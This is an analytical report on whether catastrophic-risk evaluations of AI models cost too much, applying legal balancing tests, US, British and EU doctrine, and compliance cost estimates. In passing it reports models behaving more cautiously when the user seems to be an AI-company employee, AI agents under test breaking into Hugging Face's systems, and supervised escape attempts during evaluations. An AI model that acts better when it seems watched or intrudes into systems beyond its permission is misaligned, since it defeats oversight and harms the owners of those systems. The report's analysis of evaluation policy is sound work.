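# Weighing the cost of AI evaluations against a small chance of catastrophe

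## What is being weighed against what

Laws and company policies increasingly require developers of advanced AI models to test those models for catastrophic risk. When a developer objects that a required test costs too much, a regulator, a judge, an auditor or the developer's own board has to decide whether the objection is right. The usual way to decide is a balancing test, a rule for accepting or rejecting a measure by comparing its burdens with its benefits. A town applies one when it compares the price of a traffic light with the crashes the light would prevent.

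This report considers catastrophic-risk evaluations, which are tests or audits meant to show whether an AI model could cause or enable mass harm. For example, biologists might ask a model to guide them through the steps of making a dangerous pathogen and record how far they get with its help.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which is in force, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess catastrophic risk. They must also summarize the results whenever they deploy a new frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A risk counts as catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material and if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a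 cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's evasion of its developer's or user's control. The legislature states in its findings that safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but it gives no formula for weighing that care against the risks.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires leading developers to undergo yearly independent audits of whether they follow their own published safety frameworks, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A developer that fails to get the audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million each time after that, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). At the federal level, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia,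 OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, but Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

The Illinois bill also drew the cost objection. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, asked the governor to veto it, arguing that each dollar spent on compliance "is a dollar not spent on advancing AI capabilities and safety research". NetChoice is right to count what is given up as a cost. The evaluation cost is everything people give up for an evaluation: money, staff, computing, delay and any harm the testing itself does. But NetChoice put no figure on the cost of an audit, and a comparison needs at least a range. Not all developers share the objection. The NYU center names Anthropic and OpenAI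 as exceptions to the industry's lobbying in Illinois, and OpenAI has since endorsed another proposal for mandatory outside audits, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports.

### Putting a price on harm that may not happen

The benefits of a safety measure are harms that do not occur, so they are harder to count than its costs. Analysts estimate them using expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A 1 in 100 chance of losing a $300,000 house to fire is an expected loss of $3,000.

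If the loss includes deaths, the analyst needs a way to compare them with dollars. Economists start from willingness to pay, which is the most that a person or a society would give up for a stated reduction in risk. For example, someone who buys a smoke detector for $30 shows that a slightly smaller chance of dying in a fire is worth at least $30 to them. The value of a statistical life is the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their risk of death. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide by the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives an example in which 100,000 people would each pay $100, on average, to cut their own risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $10 million. This figure does not estimate what anyone would pay to save a particular person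 from certain death.

The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. At that rate, 51 deaths come to about $724 million, so California's two thresholds, more than 50 people or more than $1 billion, represent losses of roughly the same size.

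Even this number is disputed. The Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew guidance that would have had its analysts test a value for children twice as high as for adults, because it decided that a handful of surveys was too little evidence (Federal Register, 2026). Still, the dispute is over adjustments to a quantity that economists have studied for decades. A more serious limit here is the range of risks the number is based on. The EPA points out that environmental rules typically lower a person's annual risk of death by at most 1 in 1,000, and a disaster that endangered a large share of a population would fall well outside that range.

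Such disasters are examples of tail risk, the chance of an outcome far worse than the usual range. For a company that insures houses, the usual range is some kitchen fires each year, and the tail is a fire that destroys the whole city. For an AI developer, the usual range might be fraud and bad advice, and the tail might be an epidemic that someone starts with a model's help.

Once costs and benefits are both in dollars, a policy passes what the EPA calls a benefit-cost test if its total benefits exceed its total costs. The agency warns that the test ignores who gains and who pays. This matters for AI evaluations because the developer pays for them, at least at first, while most of the people at risk have no connection to the company. An evaluation can therefore cost more than the developer gains from it, even when the total benefit to everyone is much larger than the cost.

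### The Hand formula

The best-known balancing test in American law comes from a case about a barge. On January 4, 1944, the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke away from a pier in New York Harbor shortly after a tug's crew had adjusted its lines. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it, and it sank. Two nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but nobody noticed the leak because the bargee, the attendant who looked after the barge, had gone ashore the evening before. A federal appeals court had to decide whether the bargee's absence made the barge's owner partly responsible for the loss.

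Judge Learned Hand wrote the opinion, the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). He made the owner's duty depend on three quantities: the probability *P* that the barge will break away, the gravity *L* of the injury if she does, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. The owner is liable for leaving out a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*

The right-hand side of Hand's formula is the expected loss. Hand put no numbers into the formula, but used it to organize ordinary judgments. A storm or a crowded harbor raises the danger, and part of the burden is that a bargee who lives aboard must sometimes be able to go ashore. Hand held only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, in a harbor full of wartime traffic where crews were constantly shifting barges.

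Hand saw no reason to think the bargee could have prevented the breakaway, because the men handling the lines would probably have ignored him. But he could have found the leak and called for help, so the court cut the owner's compensation for the sinking and left the compensation for the collision alone. The same reasoning applies to AI testing. A precaution deserves credit only for the part of the loss it would have removed, so its burden should be weighed against the *reduction* in expected loss, not the whole expected loss.

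Suppose an AI model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 billion loss, equivalent to about 700 deaths at the Department of Transportation's rate. The expected loss is $10 million. If a $2 million test, together with fixing what it finds, would halve the chance of disaster, it would reduce the expected loss by $5 million, or 2.5 times the test's cost. If the chance were only 1 in 1,000,000, the expected loss would be $10,000, and the same test would cost 400 times the $5,000 it saved.

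| Chance of a $10 billion loss | Expected loss | Saved by halving the chance | Verdict on a $2 million test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | $5 million | Passes |
| 1 in 2,500 | $4 million | $2 million | Breaks even |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | $500,000 | Fails |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | Fails |

Only the probability changes from row to row, so whether the test is worth its cost depends entirely on a number that nobody has measured. In testimony against the Illinois bill, NetChoice (2026) complained that the text prohibited "unreasonable" catastrophic risk without defining it, and asked whether a 0.1% or a 0.01% chance would be reasonable. The complaint has merit, because in this example the test is worth its cost at 0.1% but not at 0.01%. But a developer who calls the test excessive is also relying on some probability, stated or not.

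Hand had more evidence to work with, because vessels often broke loose and he could review more than a dozen earlier decisions about absent attendants, the oldest from 1843. He couldn't derive a percentage from them, but he could get a sense of when a barge was in danger. No comparable record exists for disasters caused by AI models. Farber (2022) argues in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a paper on how US agencies assess regulations, that cost-benefit methods work if analysts can quantify the probabilities with reasonable confidence. For catastrophes they often cannot, because the event is extremely rare or, like runaway AI, has never happened.

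### Three difficulties

The missing probability is only one way the calculation can fail. The worked example used three inputs: a $10 billion loss, a 1 in 1,000 chance of that loss, and a test that halves the chance. Any one of them can be wrong even if the other two are right. Arguments about AI evaluations often conflate these problems. NetChoice, for instance, objected in its testimony both that the bill named no acceptable probability and that no method existed for the audits. Writing a probability into the statute would address the first objection but would not give auditors a method.

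California's definition of catastrophic risk sets a minimum loss, 50 people or $1 billion, but no maximum. Suppose a disaster would kill a million people, a loss of $14.2 trillion at the Department of Transportation's rate. The $2 million test would then be worth its price even if the chance of disaster were 1 in 1,000,000, since halving that chance reduces the expected loss by $7.1 million. If analysts can keep increasing the assumed loss, they can justify a test of any price at any probability above zero. The economist Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem" of 2009 gives conditions under which the value of protection against disaster grows without limit in a similar way. Analysts therefore have to decide how much the most extreme outcomes should count and whether there is a limit to what a society would pay to avoid them.

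**Probabilities that cannot be defended.** A loss may have a clear limit, such as the value of one electricity grid, while informed people disagree by a factor of 1,000 about its likelihood and none can show the others to be wrong. This is called deep uncertainty, in which nobody can defend any probability, or any single set of probabilities, for the outcomes that matter. Farber treats it as a separate problem from ordinary risk, one that becomes especially acute if the outcome may be catastrophic. Valuing the loss more carefully will not supply the missing probability, so deep uncertainty calls for a way of choosing that does not need a single one.

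**Tests that may not detect the danger.** The result in the example depends heavily on the assumption that testing halves the chance of catastrophe. If testing lowers the chance by only one hundredth, the $2 million test saves just $100,000 at 1 in 1,000 and isn't worth its cost, even if everyone is sure of the loss and the probability. There are reasons to worry about this. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reported in September 2026 that no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit. He also described an experiment in which researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but a test can mislead if a model behaves better for the people most likely to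 be testing it. The audits that Illinois requires have a further gap, since a company can follow its own framework faithfully even if the framework doesn't cover the danger. These problems call for better tests, and for valuing each test by the chance that its result would change what somebody does, which economists call the value of information.

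## What makes a cost excessive in law and safety regulation

Under the Hand formula, a developer may refuse a precaution if it costs more than the expected loss it would prevent. A developer could therefore refuse a $3 million evaluation that lowered the expected loss by $1 million. Other legal standards treat a cost as excessive only if it exceeds the benefit by some margin. They differ in how large the margin is, who has to prove it, and what happens if nobody can quantify the benefit.

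### Clearly excessive burdens on commerce

The US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts have long inferred from this that states may not obstruct that commerce, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Opponents of state AI laws often rely on this doctrine, known as the dormant Commerce Clause.

The U.S. Supreme Court set the leading test for state laws that treat local and outside businesses alike in *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc.* (1970). Such a law stands if it has a legitimate local purpose, unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". The case involved a company that grew cantaloupes at Parker, Arizona, and packed them 31 miles away in Blythe, California. An Arizona official ordered the company to pack them in approved containers before they left the state, so that buyers would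 know such good melons came from Arizona. To comply, the company would have had to build a packing plant for about $200,000.

The Court gave no ratio for applying these words. Arizona lost partly because its interest was slight, but the justices cared more about the nature of the burden than about its size. They treated a law as almost automatically invalid if it forced a business to do work inside the state that it could do more efficiently elsewhere. A state that made AI developers run their evaluations in local laboratories would therefore risk losing in court even if the evaluations were cheap. But the Court distinguished safety laws, because judges had long accepted local regulation of safety, and it suggested that a more compelling interest might have justified even Arizona's order.

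Under *Pike*, the challenger has to prove its case and must allege a substantial burden on interstate commerce before a court weighs that burden against the law's benefits. The state has less to show, because the test counts "putative" (supposed) benefits, including those nobody has measured. Judges disagree about whether they can weigh benefits that cannot be expressed in money.

### Gross disproportion in British safety law

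In Britain the burden of proof falls on the business. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every underground road secure. An owner who failed could escape liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to prevent the failure, as the legal-advice charity CASCAIDr (2017) explains in its summary of the Court of Appeal's decision in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). In that case, Lord Justice Asquith described weighing the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner escapes liability only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

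The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, applies the same idea to workplace risks in general. Businesses must reduce these risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* tells inspectors that a business must adopt a measure unless the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, which is a stricter test than ordinary balancing. For example, spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate if it spared five workers bruised knees, but not if it prevented an explosion that could kill 150 people.

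Most cases fall between these examples, and the courts have never said at what point a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis give some rules of thumb, which its nuclear safety directorate took from evidence to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. For risks to workers, costs may reach 3 times the benefits before they count as disproportionate in this sense. For risks to the public, the factor is 2 if the risk is low and 10 if it is high. HSE stresses that these are starting points and that inspectors must judge each case separately.

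The right factor for an AI catastrophe is unclear. Each person's annual chance of dying in one might be tiny, which points toward a factor of 2, but the possible death toll would be enormous, which points toward 10. HSE tells businesses to consider both the risk to each individual and the severity of a major accident, but gives no formula for combining them.

A business is not excused from taking a safety measure just because the benefit is hard to measure. HSE allows inspectors to compare risk and sacrifice by professional judgment, and says that this is often enough without a calculation. For a new technology with no established good practice, the presumption is still that the business will take any further step that reduces the risk. If a business uses a cost-benefit analysis to argue against a measure, HSE expects it to vary its assumptions and see whether the answer changes, so an AI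 developer could not simply assume a very low probability of disaster without testing other values.

British practice also limits what a regulator can demand. According to HSE, a few employers adopting an unusually strict precaution does not make it compulsory for everyone else. Likewise, one AI company's elaborate testing program would not by itself show that a competitor's program was inadequate. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of hazardous installations, subtracts any gains to the business from a measure's cost before comparing that cost with the safety benefit. If an evaluation could catch a flaw before release and so avoid an expensive recall, the developer should deduct the expected savings from the cost of the evaluation.

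*Legislation and proportionality*, an article in the safety professionals' magazine SHP, criticises HSE's reliance on the 1949 *Edwards* case, noting that it was a personal injury claim, not a prosecution, and that it predates the 1974 act that HSE enforces.

### Two phrases in American environmental law

American environmental regulators have used two phrases for excessive cost, and the change from one to the other came up in the Supreme Court case *Entergy v. Riverkeeper* (2009). Power plants that draw cooling water from rivers crush fish against their intake screens or suck them into the cooling system. The Clean Water Act requires the intakes to use the "best technology available for minimizing adverse environmental impact" and does not mention cost.

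The EPA had to write rules for more than 500 existing plants, which together drew in or trapped over 3.4 billion aquatic organisms a year. Equipment that recirculates the water could reduce deaths by up to 98% but would cost about $3.5 billion a year. The EPA instead chose standards that would reduce deaths on the screens by 80 to 95% for $389 million a year.

The EPA also offered variances, which are looser requirements for individual sites, to plants that showed their costs would be "significantly greater than" the benefits. For about 30 years the agency had used a test that was harder on industry, whether costs were "wholly disproportionate" to benefits. Neither test set a numerical threshold. The EPA justified the change by arguing that existing plants had less room to adapt than new ones and that the older test could disrupt energy supplies. The majority in *Entergy* found this explanation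 ample, while Justice Stephen Breyer wanted the agency to justify the change properly or return to the old test.

A plant that won a variance still had to come as close as practicable to the ordinary standard. The same approach would suit AI evaluations. A developer that proved a test was too expensive would still have to run the closest affordable version, such as one with fewer trials or a smaller panel of experts.

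The case also shows that a cost-benefit comparison can depend on benefits that nobody has priced. The EPA's standards cost 4.7 times the $83 million a year in benefits that it could count, but that figure covered only the species that people catch, 1.8% of the affected fish and shellfish. Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out in his dissent that when the EPA tried to value all the aquatic life, it arrived at $735 million, nearly twice the cost. Valuing the uncaught fish at zero reversed the result, and an analyst could make the same mistake with AI by counting the fraud that an evaluation prevents, for which records exist, and entering zero for catastrophes because there are none to count.

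Stevens concluded that Congress had forbidden comparing costs and benefits in this part of the act. Breyer thought the EPA could compare them, but could also describe environmental benefits in words and avoid "futile attempts at comprehensive monetization". The majority decided only that the act did not rule out the comparison, because it deferred to the agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), though it left earlier holdings in force. If Congress passed an AI law that did not mention cost, a regulator that wanted to excuse developers from expensive tests would have to persuade a court that the best reading of the law allowed this.

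### Proportionality in the European Union

EU courts ask whether a measure is proportionate. In *Fedesa* (1990), a challenge to a ban on giving certain hormones to livestock, the European Court of Justice held that a measure must be suitable for its aim, be the least burdensome of the suitable options, and not cause disadvantages out of proportion to the aim. Where lawmakers have broad discretion, as they did over farming, a challenger wins only by showing that the measure is manifestly inappropriate. The court upheld the ban without setting a ratio of cost to benefit, and accepted that an important aim can justify even substantial losses for some traders.

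In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), a dispute over an antibiotic in animal feed, the EU's Court of First Instance held that authorities may act on a risk of unknown size before anyone has proved harm, but not on pure conjecture. A regulator would therefore need some scientific grounds for suspecting that an AI model was dangerous, but not a defensible estimate of the probability of disaster. The court also described cost-benefit analysis as one particular expression of proportionality.

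For AI, Article 56 of the EU's AI Act calls for codes of practice whose measures are proportionate to the risks, taking their severity and probability into account. The safety and security chapter of the code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which developers sign voluntarily, applies this principle to how closely developers examine a model and how much they document. The principle sets no limit on cost. Signatories also commit to using independent outside evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified, and neither exception depends on price.

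Scaling the effort to the risk is sensible, but it is partly circular when the effort is testing. A developer needs some idea of how dangerous a model is to decide how thoroughly to test it, and the tests are supposed to provide that idea. One solution is to start with cheap tests and run expensive ones only if the early results are worrying.

### A cost of three against a benefit of one

Suppose again that an evaluation costs $3 million and lowers the expected loss by $1 million, and that both figures are sound. The table applies each standard to this case by analogy, since none of them has a settled meaning for AI.

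| Standard | Who must prove what | Must the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand formula | The accuser, that the precaution was worth its cost | No |
| *Pike* | The challenger, that the burden on commerce is clearly excessive | Probably, if a state law requires it |
| British law, low risk to the public (factor of 2) | The business, that the cost is grossly disproportionate | No |
| British law, risk to workers (factor of 3) | The business, as above | Yes, but only just |
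| British law, high risk to the public (factor of 10) | The business, as above | Yes |
| "Significantly greater than" the benefits | The business, that it deserves a variance | Probably not, but it owes the nearest practicable substitute |
| "Wholly disproportionate" to the benefits | The business, that the cost is out of all proportion | Probably |
| EU proportionality | The challenger, that the measure is manifestly inappropriate | Probably, unless a cheaper test would do as well |

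A finding that a cost is "not excessive" means little unless the person making it names the standard. Even under British law alone, the same evaluation could be optional or compulsory depending on how the regulator classified the risk.

Gross disproportion favors safety, but its margins are too small to make up for the uncertainty about the probability of an AI catastrophe. The $2 million test in the earlier example broke even at a 1 in 2,500 chance of disaster. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to run it at any chance above 1 in 25,000. But if one expert thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000 and another thinks it is 1 in 1,000,000, they will still disagree about whether the developer must run the test.

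### Can judges compare unlike things?

Some judges reject weighing costs against benefits. In *Bendix Autolite v. Midwesco* (1988), a case about Ohio's time limits for suing out-of-state companies, Justice Antonin Scalia complained that weighing a law's burdens on commerce against its benefits was like judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". Philosophers call such things incommensurable, meaning that they have no common scale.

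Scalia's objection came up again in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in spaces too small to turn around in. The state imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere, and two industry groups argued that this cost clearly outweighed any benefit to Californians. The groups lost five to four, but the justices divided on two separate points.

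| Justices | Can courts weigh these costs and benefits? | Did the producers allege a substantial burden? |
|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No |
| Barrett | No | Yes |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes |

Six justices thought that courts could do the weighing, and five thought that the alleged burden was substantial, but only four held both views, and the producers needed five. The producers' use of the *Pike* test therefore failed, but *Ross* left the test itself in place.

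Justice Neil Gorsuch argued that judges have no neutral rule for comparing some farmers' dollars with other people's moral objection to cruelty. He wrote that voters and legislators should make such choices, and that the producers were free to ask Congress for a national rule. In his view, a law survives because judges cannot weigh its costs against its benefits. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that courts often have no way to avoid comparing unlike things. They have weighed clean streets against the freedom to hand out leaflets, and a suspect's privacy against the need for surgery to recover evidence. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that judges can make such comparisons but thought they should be cautious. In *Entergy*, Breyer had argued more generally that every real choice involves weighing advantages against disadvantages, so a ban on doing it would be hard to enforce.

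Roberts's argument is the stronger one for AI evaluations. HSE concedes that comparing risk with sacrifice is like comparing apples and pears, so it converts both into money. Unlike California's moral interest in the treatment of pigs, most of what an AI catastrophe would destroy can be converted this way, since analysts already put dollar values on property and on small risks of death.

A common scale still leaves the probability unknown. On this problem, Gorsuch's point about who should decide is stronger than his point about units. If the decision rests on a guess, there is a good case for leaving it to legislators, whom voters can remove.

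### The dispute over state AI laws

The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, invokes the dormant Commerce Clause against state laws on AI models. a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* argues that recent state proposals have effects outside the state, and that the resulting costs to interstate commerce "substantially outweigh their in-state benefits". It accepts that a recent Supreme Court ruling narrowed the doctrine, but says it is still very much in force.

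This position has some support. Sotomayor noted in *Ross* that the Court had once struck down a state law on corporate takeover bids, in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), even though the law neither discriminated against outsiders nor regulated transport. Lower courts also still enforce limits on laws that reach beyond a state's borders. In 2025, a federal appeals court struck down Minnesota's attempt to control the prices at which drug manufacturers sell to wholesalers outside the state, according to *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), an industry memo from the American Innovators Network. The memo acknowledges that the law is less clear for statutes that regulate conduct generally, both in and out of state, without controlling prices.

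AI models also differ from pork in a way that helps the challengers. Gorsuch observed that a pork producer could keep the meat bound for California separate from the rest. A developer usually trains one model and offers it everywhere, so if a state's rules delay the model's release, customers across the country may have to wait. Roberts, in his partial dissent, would have counted such market-wide effects as well as the direct cost of compliance.

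The words "local benefits" could help them even more, because the *Pike* test, read literally, excludes benefits to people in other states. An engineered epidemic would cross state lines, so most of the people a state's AI law protects live elsewhere. California has about 12% of the US population. If the $1 million benefit in the example were spread evenly across the country, only about $120,000 of it would be local, and the $3 million evaluation would cost 25 times its local benefit instead of 3 times.

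A court probably would not do that arithmetic, because the case for deferring to the states is stronger. A majority in *Ross* agreed that the core purpose of the *Pike* test is to expose hidden favoritism toward local businesses. A safety law that treats every large developer alike shows no obvious favoritism, and California's law falls heavily on companies based in California. Illinois's law is easier to challenge because the leading developers are based elsewhere, but most of the pork producers in *Ross* were also based outside the state whose law they challenged. The majority also urged "extreme caution" before judges strike down state laws on this ground, and the Court in *Pike* gave safety laws particular respect. Gorsuch and the two justices who joined this part of his opinion refused to review California's laws more strictly because its market is so valuable, since that would give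 voters in large states less power to regulate than voters in small ones.

a16z's claim also needs evidence on both sides of the comparison. Costs that "substantially outweigh" benefits may still not be "clearly excessive", and nobody can show that the benefits are small without estimating how likely a catastrophe is. Since the challenger has to prove its case, the missing probability favors the state.

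The federal government has taken the challengers' side. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws, and in January 2026 the department announced a task force to do it. The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* describes the order as at odds with how the doctrine has evolved. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* calls it ironic that courts might use the Commerce Clause to undo the state laws that Congress had decided to leave alone.

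The lawsuits of 2026 have done little to settle the question. In April Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems, arguing among other things that the law fails the *Pike* test, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) reports that the Department of Justice joined the case, contending that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. On April 27 a magistrate judge suspended enforcement. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that favors limited government, counts this as the task force's first victory, but HR Dive reports that the judge granted a joint motion. Colorado had agreed to the pause, so the order did not decide whether the law's costs were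 excessive.

In Minnesota, xAI challenged a ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images, relying only on the First Amendment. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a judge refused in September to block the ban, mainly because the company had waited too long to sue, and did not discuss whether its arguments were likely to succeed. Neither Minnesota's law nor Colorado's deals with catastrophic risk. In none of these cases did a court apply the *Pike* test to a frontier-AI safety law, though a court may have done so elsewhere.

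A California ruling best indicates what a developer would need to challenge an evaluation as excessive. In March a federal judge refused xAI's request to block a state law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. The judge objected to the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about how the industry develops its models. A developer should expect the same response unless it can produce figures for what the evaluation costs.

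## What evaluations cost

Published figures cover only some of the costs. The computing, staff and auditors needed to evaluate a frontier model seem to cost between several hundred thousand dollars and a few million, while training one costs hundreds of millions. A delayed release or an accident during a test could cost far more. How much of these costs a law imposes depends on what it requires.

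### What current and proposed laws require

California's SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes a bargain in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies can check their claims. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's legislature first passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped after negotiations. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reports that industry had heavy influence in those negotiations.

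Illinois kept its audit requirement. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the yearly audits begin a year later. The auditor must report whether the developer complies with the law's section on safety frameworks, recommend improvements and assess internal controls, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). None of these tasks requires new tests on a model, so an Illinois audit should cost much less than a full technical evaluation.

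Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the state's legislature has also passed SB 813, which requires a state agency, by January 1, 2028, to certify independent organizations that can test frontier models. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate models that pose systemic risk, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

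Congress has passed nothing comparable. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes the FRONTIER Act, which required independent audits when its sponsors introduced it in July. OpenAI supports parts of the bill, according to CBS News. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares the revised bill with two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. All three would set up federal evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. Making a developer wait for approval could cost much more than a yearly audit, even if both involve the same amount of testing.

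### Computing, staff and auditors

The clearest public figure for the cost of computing comes from an investigation of an accident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that the investigators used about $400,000 of API credits, which pay for access to a developer's models. They needed so much because they had over a thousand very long transcripts to analyze and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

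OpenAI gave METR the credits for free, and METR took no payment. The $400,000 is still a cost, whoever pays it, but it may overstate what OpenAI gave up, since running a model usually costs a developer less than customers pay. The full price would be right only if METR's work displaced paying customers.

METR's staff time probably cost less than the computing. Even if all three investigators had worked full-time for the four weeks between their arrival and the report's publication, at salaries of $500,000 a year, their time would have cost about $115,000. That excludes the time of the OpenAI employees who collected data and answered questions. METR's next inquiry, into similar incidents at Anthropic, will be longer, under an agreement that runs for eight weeks and can be extended, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

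These amounts are small compared with the cost of training. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which put the most expensive training runs in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Spending $400,000 on computing for evaluations would add 0.2% to the cost of a $200 million run.

A more complete estimate comes from the *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. The analysis estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, which were stricter than the other versions then under negotiation. It counted only costs beyond those of the testing companies already did.

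| Added cost per model | Trained with 10^24 operations | Trained with 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Five staff for internal evaluations | €362,500 (3 months) | €644,042 (5.3 months) |
| Outside evaluators | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | about €824,000 | about €1.4 million |
| Share of the investment in the model | 1.34% | 0.07% |

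The Future Society wanted stricter rules, which gave it a reason to keep its estimate low, but several of its assumptions raise the estimate. For instance, it used San Francisco salaries and assumed that each model would fail its first outside evaluation and need another. The fees for outside evaluators are the weakest figures in the table, because academics and nonprofits did most of this work without charging a market price. The organization therefore relied on experts' opinions and on prices in other regulated industries.

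The percentages also depend on what counts as the investment. The Future Society included the full price of the chips, although developers can reuse them for later models. It put the investment in GPT-4 at €457 million and the cost of compliance at about €1 million, or 0.22% of the investment. Epoch AI's method includes only each model's share of the hardware cost, which puts the cost of training GPT-4 in the tens of millions of dollars. Compliance would then be a few percent of the training cost, which is still modest.

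Compliance estimates in general have a poor record, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, an essay from AEI, a think tank that favors free markets. The official estimate for California's rules on privacy risk assessments was 120 hours of work per business in the first year. Claude and Grok, asked to play compliance officers for the essay, projected 400 to 580 hours. At the official rate of $56.40 an hour cited in the essay, that would raise the cost per business from about $6,800 to between $23,000 and $33,000. These projections are chatbot guesses rather than measurements, and privacy paperwork is a poor guide to testing frontier models. Still, if The Future Society's estimate for the largest models were too low by a factor of five, the cost would be about €7 million, or 0.35% of the investment.

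Studies with human participants could add a good deal to the cost. To find out whether a model helps beginners do dangerous biology, researchers may have to watch people attempt harmless versions of the work, some with the model and some without. Few prices for such studies are public, but as a rough illustration, paying 100 participants $40 an hour for 20 hours a week over eight weeks would cost $640,000, not counting laboratory space, supplies or supervision. The eight weeks may matter more than the money, because extra computers can't make people learn laboratory skills faster.

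Other parts of the work should get cheaper. The Institute for Law & AI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that AI systems will be able to run evaluations, report the results and monitor for incidents, and that estimates of the cost of regulation should take this into account. But the savings may be limited, since METR's automated reading still required $400,000 of computing and people to check for mistakes.

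### Secrecy and security

An outside evaluation can reveal valuable information that a developer wants to keep private, but if that information is withheld, the public may learn less from the evaluation. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, to protect its intellectual property. METR also acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some editing decisions.

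Security costs are harder to separate from ordinary business spending. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the precautions the company now asks of outside organizations that test its models' hacking abilities with safeguards reduced. Testers should run the model in an isolated computing environment, check the isolation before every evaluation, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and monitor the test as it runs. These precautions add to the cost of evaluations, though Anthropic gives no price for them.

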